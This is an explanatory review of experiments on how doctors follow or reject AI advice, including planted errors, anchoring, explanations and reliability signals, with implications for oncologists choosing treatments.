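The label changed a patient's chance of receiving the drug by 34 percentage points when the drug worked and by 42 when it didn't. These are large effects, with averages of 0.91 times the standard deviation across doctors in one experiment and 0.95 times in the other. But some doctors resisted the labels. If the effect followed a bell curve across doctors, about one in six treated the two groups of patients alike or favoured the "lowly sensitive" patients.

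When the drug was effective, the false label led an average doctor to treat about ten fewer "lowly sensitive" imaginary patients than "highly sensitive" ones, which would mean about five fewer recoveries. By the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness almost correctly for the "lowly sensitive" group, at 51 instead of 50, but overrated it for the "highly sensitive" group.

The doctors saw some evidence against the labels, since about 70% of treated patients recovered whichever label they had. But an average doctor treated only about 27 "highly sensitive" and 17 "lowly sensitive" patients, so the difference between the two recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. A doctor could not have ruled out a modest difference in sensitivity. Most doctors also left very few "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to see how those patients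 did without the drug.

The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. An average doctor gave it to about 35 patients and withheld it from about 25, and both groups recovered equally often. Even allowing for chance, that evidence would not support ratings of 67.6 and 47.2. The AI labels explain only part of this error, because the doctors also overrated the drug in patients the AI had labeled "lowly sensitive". People tend to credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, which psychologists call an illusion of causality. The labels can account for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings, but without a group of doctors who saw no labels, it is impossible to tell whether the labels raised one rating, lowered the other or did both.

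Doctors who liked AI more, or who judged this AI more reliable, did not follow its labels significantly more often. After treating all 60 patients, doctors in the effective-drug group still rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability on average.

Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. The doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no medical histories to consult. They saw the AI's label before they could form their own view. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, and the researchers suspect most assumed it had. Following the label may therefore have been sensible given how little they knew, and the researchers concede they can't fully separate this from bias. But a doctor who starts with reasonable trust in the label should lose some of it as the patients' results come in, and many of these doctors apparently did not.

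### Choosing real drugs and doses

Clinicians were harder to sway when they were choosing among drugs they knew. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, on imaginary patients with depression. Each clinician chose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation from a simulated AI. The recommendation was wrong in a third of those 12. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

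Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). The clinicians' average score was 0.357 without advice, 0.299 with wrong advice and 0.384 with right advice. Only the fall with wrong advice was statistically significant. Scores were lowest, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with a list of the patient details that had supposedly produced it.

The clinicians lost much more accuracy by ignoring right advice than by following wrong advice. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667, because two thirds of the recommendations were right. The clinicians scored 0.356 with the AI's help, almost exactly what they scored alone. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

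This is strong evidence that the clinicians relied too little on the AI by the experiment's own standard, but that standard is debatable. Several antidepressants can be reasonable for the same patient, so a clinician who preferred one of the others could score poorly without making a mistake that mattered. The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn how much to trust any of them.

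For treatments with no agreed right answer, an experiment can only measure how much advice influences doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied 86 intensive-care doctors prescribing for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors set doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or an AI's recommended doses with an explanation.

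The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and other doctors' doses shifted it by 70. Only the AI's effect was statistically significant. These averages count changes in either direction, so ordinary variation between doctors would produce some shift even if every doctor ignored the advice. The comparison with colleagues is also uneven, because their doses were real prescriptions and differed from the AI's. The experiment shows that AI advice can change a prescription, but not that the new dose was worse.

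More recent work on sepsis is encouraging about how doctors handle poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then asked 228 American critical care physicians to make six complex decisions with the system's imperfect advice.

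Physicians who received a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for physicians who received less prescriptive advice. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen it in only 31.8%. Sivaraman and colleagues think a definite recommendation, even a poor one, probably prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment. This is plausible, and it would mean that an oncologist could benefit from a conflicting recommendation even when it was wrong. But doing better than 31.8% is weak evidence of a benefit, because doctors who ignored the AI completely might have done so too.

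### A trial with planted errors

In a randomised trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot gives doctors wrong diagnostic advice. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026, and the preprint is titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically.

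Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual reference sources. For 22 of the 44 physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases, while the other 22 received recommendations with no planted errors. The trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

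Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and up to three next steps. Each correct item earned one point, and a partly correct next step earned half a point. The participant's choice of the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer and nine if it was a reasonable alternative, so the final percentage depends heavily on that choice.

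Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). On the most likely diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

The 14-point gap probably understates how often wrong advice changed a diagnosis, because only three of the six cases contained a planted error. If the gap is an average over all six, and the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the gap on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. Some participants also never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read its wrong advice was presumably larger.

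On the other hand, part of the gap may be a benefit of good advice, because every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT:

gap between groups = gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice

The antidepressant experiment shows why a study needs a group that gets no advice. The difference between right and wrong advice was 0.085. Compared with no advice, right advice produced a gain of 0.027 and wrong advice a loss of 0.058. Comparing only right and wrong advice would have made wrong advice look about one and a half times as harmful as it was. Qazi and colleagues can't separate the two effects because they had no group working without ChatGPT.

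The same problem affects the most alarming figures in the field, which come from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review gives these results for the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

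| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by more than 33 percentage points. But they were assigning each mammogram to a category on a standard reporting scale, and they might have miscategorized some even without the AI's suggestion.

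Other studies have generally found the same effect, though its size varies. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that analysed right and wrong AI advice separately. Wrong advice often reduced diagnostic performance, although participants tended to be less confident in their decisions after receiving it. In a dermatology study cited by Nagendran and colleagues, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with the AI when it was wrong.

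### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information impairs reasoning whatever its source. If they are right, the physicians in the ChatGPT trial might have made the same mistakes after reading the errors in a textbook or hearing them from a senior colleague. The trial would still show over-reliance, since participants did worse with bad advice, but not automation bias, because the errors would have misled them just as much if they hadn't come from AI.

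In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were accurate and two were not. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

Both groups did much worse with inaccurate advice, and the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Among the 138 radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% never did. Among the 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, 42% were wrong every time and 17% never were. Each doctor received wrong advice on only two cases, so these figures are a rough guide to how an individual doctor would usually behave.

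The radiologists also rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not stop them from following it. Oncologists who say they are sceptical of AI may therefore be no better than others at rejecting its mistakes.

An earlier experiment by Vinas and colleagues also supports the objection. In 2025 they reported that false patient labels misled members of the public much as such labels later misled doctors, although the researchers had not said the labels came from an AI.

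Another difficulty is that doctors make mistakes of their own, and some will match the AI's. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in 2026, tested an AI that suggested diagnoses while a physician talked to a simulated patient. When the AI was wrong, physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases if they could see its suggestion and in 40.4% if they could not. Most of what looked like over-reliance could therefore have been mistakes the doctors would have made anyway, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

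To settle the matter, a trial would need two more groups than Qazi and colleagues had. One would work through the cases without advice, to show how many mistakes doctors make alone. The other would receive the same planted errors, word for word, attributed to a human colleague. Suppose doctors scored 80% without advice and 65% with wrong advice from ChatGPT. If they also scored 65% when the advice was attributed to a colleague, the objection would be right and the problem would be bad advice in general. If they scored 78% with that attribution, most of the harm would come from believing that the advice was automated.

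Several experiments include one of these comparisons, but none of them has both with the same wrong advice.

| Experiment | Did some decisions involve no advice? | Did doctors get the same wrong advice from a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinas and colleagues | No | No |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Yes | No, the other doctors' doses differed from the AI's |
| Qazi and colleagues | No | No |
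| Gaube and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Simulated primary care consultations | Yes, the AI's suggestions were hidden | No |

The choice of remedy for bad advice depends on its source, because a warning about AI will not help much if doctors are just as easily misled by each other. A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests one remedy on 72 physicians.

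### What doctors gain from right advice

Doctors who are willing to change their decisions can be misled by bad advice, but they can also correct their own mistakes. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) measured how much doctors gain from being willing to switch. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with a worrying episode of breathlessness and fatigue. They answered four questions about risk, treatment and where to send the patient, consulted GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

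The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see a white man play the patient and half to see a Black woman. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second, a gain of about 18 points in each. Much of the improvement came from one question. The right answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% of physicians chose it at first. Another 62% would have arranged an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have waited a week to see the patient again.

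This is useful evidence because the physicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. But no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from having a second chance. GPT-4 could not view the heart tracing that the physicians had to interpret, so the researchers gave it a written description that spelled out a subtle abnormality. Goh and colleagues doubt that this help explains the benefit, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without that finding.

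When the researchers put the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. The physicians in this study improved their answers by following the chatbot's advice, but if they had received that recommendation, some could have switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

Better-controlled evidence also suggests that AI can help doctors decide how to manage patients. A trial summarised in NEJM Clinician randomly assigned 92 physicians to use conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better on five complex cases. But Goh and colleagues cite another randomised trial, of 50 physicians making diagnoses, in which access to a language model brought no significant improvement.

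A study of ear disease shows most clearly how AI advice can both help and harm diagnosis, because it recorded clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports 1,300 image assessments by specialists and trainees. The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of them, and the clinician switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those cases (79.2%). The AI's diagnosis was right in 379 of the 395 and wrong in 16.

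By a rough estimate from the published totals, clinicians who started with the right diagnosis switched to a wrong one in about three in ten of the conflicts where the AI was wrong. There were between 41 and 46 such conflicts, and the clinician ended up wrong in 13 of them. Clinicians changed their answers more often when the AI was right, accepting more than 80% of its corrections to a wrong first diagnosis. The rate of giving up a right diagnosis varies between specialties, and an experiment with pathologists found a rate of 7%.

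The study also shows that over-reliance on AI is easy to overcount. In 46 of the 1,300 assessments, clinicians changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the right diagnosis, so following its advice could not have caused the error.

### An oncologist with a plan, time and colleagues

When an AI recommends a different treatment, an oncologist has usually already formed a plan, can often wait a few days before acting, and can ask colleagues. Among these experiments, the closest match to that situation comes from intensive care. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 doctors in a simulated ward, which had a mannequin, patient charts, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors assessed six patients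 with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for each before seeing the AI's recommendation, which was unsafe for two of the patients.

The doctors could change their prescriptions, and they also said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would either stop or ask for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations. Doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice and in 57% after they saw an unsafe recommendation. The nurse then made three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation, and persuaded only two doctors, both junior, to let it through.

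These doctors did better than those in most of the other experiments. They had their own plan, no time pressure and the option of senior help, all of which may have helped, but the study can't separate these effects. The mistakes were also easy to spot because the researchers defined an unsafe recommendation as an extreme overdose or underdose. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped.

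A wrong result from a cancer test would usually be harder to notice. Suppose the AI test wrongly predicts that the 70-year-old man with prostate cancer will not benefit from hormone therapy. Negative results are common, so his would not look unusual. To catch the error, his oncologist would have to check the information on the test order or find a reason to think that the trial does not apply to him.

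More time helps only if the doctor uses it to reassess the patient. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors in their study. When the AI's recommendation was unsafe, the doctors looked more at its screen but not significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor. They may already have had the information they needed, but an oncologist with several days to decide could also fail to recheck the patient's information, and the extra time would then do nothing to test the plan.

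AI can also change decisions that doctors make as a group. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in tumour boards, reports that boards changed about 15% of their decisions after seeing an AI's output. It is unknown how many of these changes were for better or worse. A board is most likely to reject a wrong recommendation if some members assess the case before hearing what the AI recommends.

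None of these experiments tested the effect of FDA authorisation. Festor and colleagues told the doctors in their study that the AI had performed well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively. An oncologist might trust an authorised tool more. This would do little harm if the tool was seldom wrong, but it could make the tool's errors harder to catch.

Behaviour may also differ when the patients are real. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's report on a patient before the consultation. Their notes, diagnoses and treatment plans did not differ detectably from those of specialists without the report, so there was no sign that they copied it. But the researchers had not planted errors in the reports, so the trial didn't test whether the specialists would have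 caught one.

Oncologists also wait much longer to discover a mistake than the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, who learned each patient's outcome immediately and still trusted the false labels.

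## What makes doctors defer too much or too little, and what changes it?

Doctors tend to follow AI advice more closely when they see it before forming their own view and, in some experiments, when they are inexperienced or short of time. Having doctors write down their own plan first looks promising, as does showing them how reliable each recommendation is, but neither has worked every time. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments on diagnosis, using photographs, scans or written cases, and none involved oncologists choosing a regimen.

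A remedy can reduce over-reliance and still do harm if it also leads doctors to reject good advice. Suppose doctors and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right in 70 cases and the doctors in 30. If the doctors follow 80% of the AI's correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, 74 patients get the right treatment. A general warning about AI might lower both rates by 20 percentage points. The doctors would then follow six wrong recommendations instead of 12, but they would also reject 14 more correct ones, and only 66 patients would get the right treatment. A warning that lowers both rates equally helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the conflicts. Otherwise, a remedy has to make doctors better at telling good advice from bad.

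### Seeing the AI's advice first

An oncologist who reads the AI's recommendation before examining the case may interpret the case in light of it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how this order affects doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

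In the experiment, 153 primary care physicians each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to diagnose before seeing the AI's answer, and the others to see the answer along with the photograph. The first group could then revise its diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer, while the second reconsidered with the answer hidden.

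Xu and colleagues called a participant "deferential" if they were right only about photographs that the AI also got right. Among physicians who received a written explanation from a language model, seeing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points, the largest rise for any type of explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, reports that the researchers had not expected to see the effect so clearly in experienced clinicians. But the experiment divided the physicians into eight groups of about 19 people, so the rise amounts to about four people.

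Seeing the AI's advice first did not significantly change the physicians' final accuracy. The AI was right about roughly four in five photographs, so deferring to it usually led to the right answer. Xu and colleagues report that seeing the advice first led to worse results when the AI was wrong.

A second trial found that seeing the AI's analysis first could even be an advantage. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using conventional resources such as Google, then gave the AI their answers and could revise them after reading its reply.

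| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap smaller than about ten points. But the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

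The two studies are compatible if anchoring does most of its harm when the AI is wrong. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, and their AI alone scored higher than physicians working without it. In those conditions, a doctor loses little by starting from the AI's answer. An oncologist usually doesn't know whether a particular recommendation is wrong, and forming a plan first gives them something to compare it with.

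### Writing down a plan first

Researchers call this kind of remedy cognitive forcing, because it interrupts automatic acceptance by making people think before they see or accept the advice. Cancer doctors could adopt it easily, since they have usually settled on a regimen before a test result arrives. The oncologist would:

1. Write down the planned regimen, the reasons for it, and what kind of result would change it.
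2. Obtain the AI's recommendation from the patient's data alone, without showing it the plan.
3. Compare the two and check the facts on which they differ.

For the 70-year-old man with prostate cancer, the note might read "four months of hormone therapy, because 9 of 16 cores put him in the unfavourable group". When the test came back negative, the oncologist would know at once that the plan depended on the core count, and could recheck it. A hospital could require the note in its sign-off rules.

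The second step is needed because language models can also anchor on the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. This happened despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A doctor may take this agreement as confirmation, even though the AI has partly copied the doctor's own answer.

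*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a clinician's input on 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 published cases. Adding a clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the correct one made the models less likely to include it, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest fall, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was barely affected. The models also repeated some of the clinician's harmful suggestions. Telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain restored the lost accuracy. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, but an oncologist can avoid the problem with any model by leaving the plan out of the first question. A test such as Artera's, which works from slides and a few clinical facts, never receives the plan and so cannot copy it.

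Writing down a plan could also make under-reliance worse. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who judged a classroom problem before seeing the AI's advice were less easily misled by it. The researchers warn, though, that committing to a first answer may also stop people from accepting good advice. Deciding beforehand what result would change the plan might help, but these experiments did not test it.

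Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier research, it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But the same summary cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias. They worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The methods that reduce over-reliance most also tend to frustrate users, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). The note doesn't protect an oncologist who fills it in as a formality after reading the AI report.

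### Explanations

Experiments give only limited support to the common assumption that doctors catch more of an AI's mistakes when it explains itself. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. In an early test, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported that image-based explanations did not protect hospital clinicians from being misled by a deliberately biased AI.

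The *Nature Medicine* study compared showing only the AI's diagnosis and confidence with three types of explanation: highlights on the important parts of the photograph, similar photographs, and a written explanation from a language model. Besides the physicians, 623 members of the public took part and decided whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma.

Written explanations made the public follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

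| Change in the public's accuracy | Bare answer | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

Even so, the written explanation did more good than harm overall, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 photographs. By these figures, it would work better than the AI's answer alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But it still misled some people, and that risk also matters for oncologists who leave the choice to the patient, since a patient may find a well-written explanation convincing even when it is wrong.

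The physicians responded differently. AI answers without an explanation raised the accuracy of their leading diagnosis by 25.8 points, and answers with a written explanation raised it by 17.7 points. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (DHInsights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "performed best" with no explanation, which is a stronger conclusion than the result supports. Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

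Xu and colleagues found that wrong answers from the AI barely changed physicians' accuracy, and they credit the physicians' expertise. But the task was so hard that the physicians' leading diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. If they did about as badly on the photographs that the AI got wrong, their accuracy couldn't have fallen much. The researchers also tested 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, so expertise probably does offer some protection. It is less clear how much it would protect doctors on a task they usually get right.

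The type of explanation made a large difference in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

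| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy compared with no AI** | +5.0 points (not significant) | +2.5 points (not significant) | +12.2 points |
| **Followed the AI when it was right** | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct, and for the list they refer to the diagnosis ranked first. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. They did better than the single-diagnosis group mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%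 for the single diagnosis). Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after the researchers adjusted for this, but not when the researchers looked only at cases where all three types of advice were equally right or wrong.

The radiologists did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some who "followed" it may have reached the same answer anyway. Still, the result for the list is a warning for cancer care, where software may rank several drugs. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for a sixth possibility because a list of five looks complete. An oncologist shown five ranked regimens may likewise not ask whether the right one is missing.

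An explanation is most useful when it is easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The breast cancer tool that Colliver and colleagues propose would meet this condition when it displayed a tumour's grade, which an oncologist can compare with the pathology report in seconds. A paragraph of fluent reasoning about slide features would not, because the oncologist would need a pathologist to check it.

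### Time pressure, experience and confidence

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how all three affect reliance on AI. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images of tumour tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells, which could change the patient's treatment. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a real, imperfect AI. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

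Rosbach and colleagues judged estimates against a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of genetic test. An estimate was right if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. They counted automation bias when an expert was right alone but then wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%.

That 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so it can't be compared with the rate of about three in ten in the ear disease study, which counted only conflicts in which the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 may also have had little to do with the AI, because people's estimates vary from day to day and no group repeated the task without AI. In another 29 estimates, the AI's advice led an expert from the wrong side of the threshold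 to the right one. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error in the percentages.

The researchers also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate:

reliance = distance from own estimate to final estimate ÷ (that distance + distance from final estimate to AI's estimate)

A reliance score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. Suppose the true figure is 22%. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance score of 0.5. Although the expert moved only halfway to the AI's estimate, the change counts as automation bias because the final answer is on the wrong side of the 25% threshold.

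| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Average error without AI** | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| **Average error with AI** | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| **Average reliance on AI** | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| **Right estimates overturned** | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| **Average error in those 19 cases** | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Experts relied on the AI more when they had a countdown, and the difference was statistically significant. They did not cross the threshold in the wrong direction more often. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, but there were only 19 with the countdown and 19 without, and their severity varied widely, so that difference could be due to chance.

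Doctors in a hurry may also defer too little. *SimClinician* (2025) cites evidence that physicians under mental strain are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, to preserve their autonomy. Accepting and rejecting advice are both quicker than checking it, so a hurried doctor might do either. An oncologist can usually take a few days over a treatment decision, and the obvious remedy is to use some of that time to check the AI's recommendation.

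More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by about 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, or about 0.18 between those with less than five years' experience and those with more than 15. This fits the Hackensack study of Watson, in which oncologists working outside their speciality changed far more choices than breast specialists did. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), which reports a study in kidney medicine and obstetrics, warns that junior clinicians may also treat an AI's output as a settled conclusion. But lower reliance helps only when the AI is wrong, and Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced doctors may also make too little use of good advice. A less experienced oncologist who disagrees with an AI has good reason to ask a specialist instead of deciding alone.

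Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more. The AI raised average confidence from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5. The reassurance an oncologist feels after reading an AI report may therefore come from the report itself, so oncologists should be careful about treating it as evidence.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed 20 hours of it and still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

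### Showing how reliable each recommendation is

Another approach is to tell doctors which recommendations deserve more scrutiny. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted by the same team in June 2026, reports a randomised trial of this approach in 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

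The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also received a "nudge". These physicians first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, to give them a realistic idea of its overall performance. Each recommendation then came with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, such as red for low confidence. Each rating was an average from three language models from different families.

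Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the score averages all six cases and the nudge made no difference to the three without errors, the gain on the three with errors would be about 15 points. That would be a large improvement from a simple change to the screen. But the confidence interval is wide, and because the physicians received the general accuracy figure and the coloured signals together, the trial can't show which of them raised the score. The overall score also can't show whether a low rating led some physicians to reject good advice.

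The errors may have been unusually easy to flag because the researchers had inserted them on purpose, and three other language models could compare the altered advice with their own answers. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make the same mistake and give it a green light. The nudge would then make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

An oncologist usually can't ask three other models to rate a pathology test, but the test's own score can provide a simpler signal. For example, a yellow light could mark an ArteraAI Breast score so close to the cutoff that a rescan might change the category.

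### Withholding the least reliable advice

Doctors do not always heed signals that an AI's confidence is low. In an experiment on knee injuries, 40 clinicians diagnosed 200 MRI scans with and without AI. A colour bar showed the AI's confidence, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to trust low-confidence answers. Overall, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, but in part of the low-confidence range they did worse with it than without it. In interviews afterwards, they denied that the AI had misled them.

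The researchers therefore proposed hiding the AI's answer when it was more likely to mislead than to help. They compared each clinician's diagnoses with and without AI, and found that the AI had corrected 833 mistakes and overturned 132 right diagnoses. They then estimated how the chance of each outcome varied with the AI's raw output, a number from 0 (no torn ligament) to 1 (torn ligament). The software would withhold its answer when the output was between about 0.10 and 0.88, where the AI was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one.

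| | All advice shown | Least reliable advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Right diagnoses overturned** | 132 | 77 |
| **Mistakes corrected** | 833 | 806 |
| **Total mistakes with AI** | 290 | 265 |

Withholding advice on 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented about 42% of the cases in which the AI misled a clinician, but would also have prevented 3% of its corrections. The clinicians never used the system this way; the researchers simulated the result by replacing assisted diagnoses with unassisted ones. They also chose the range and tested it on the same scans, which tends to make a method look better than it is. In practice, clinicians might also infer something from the missing advice.

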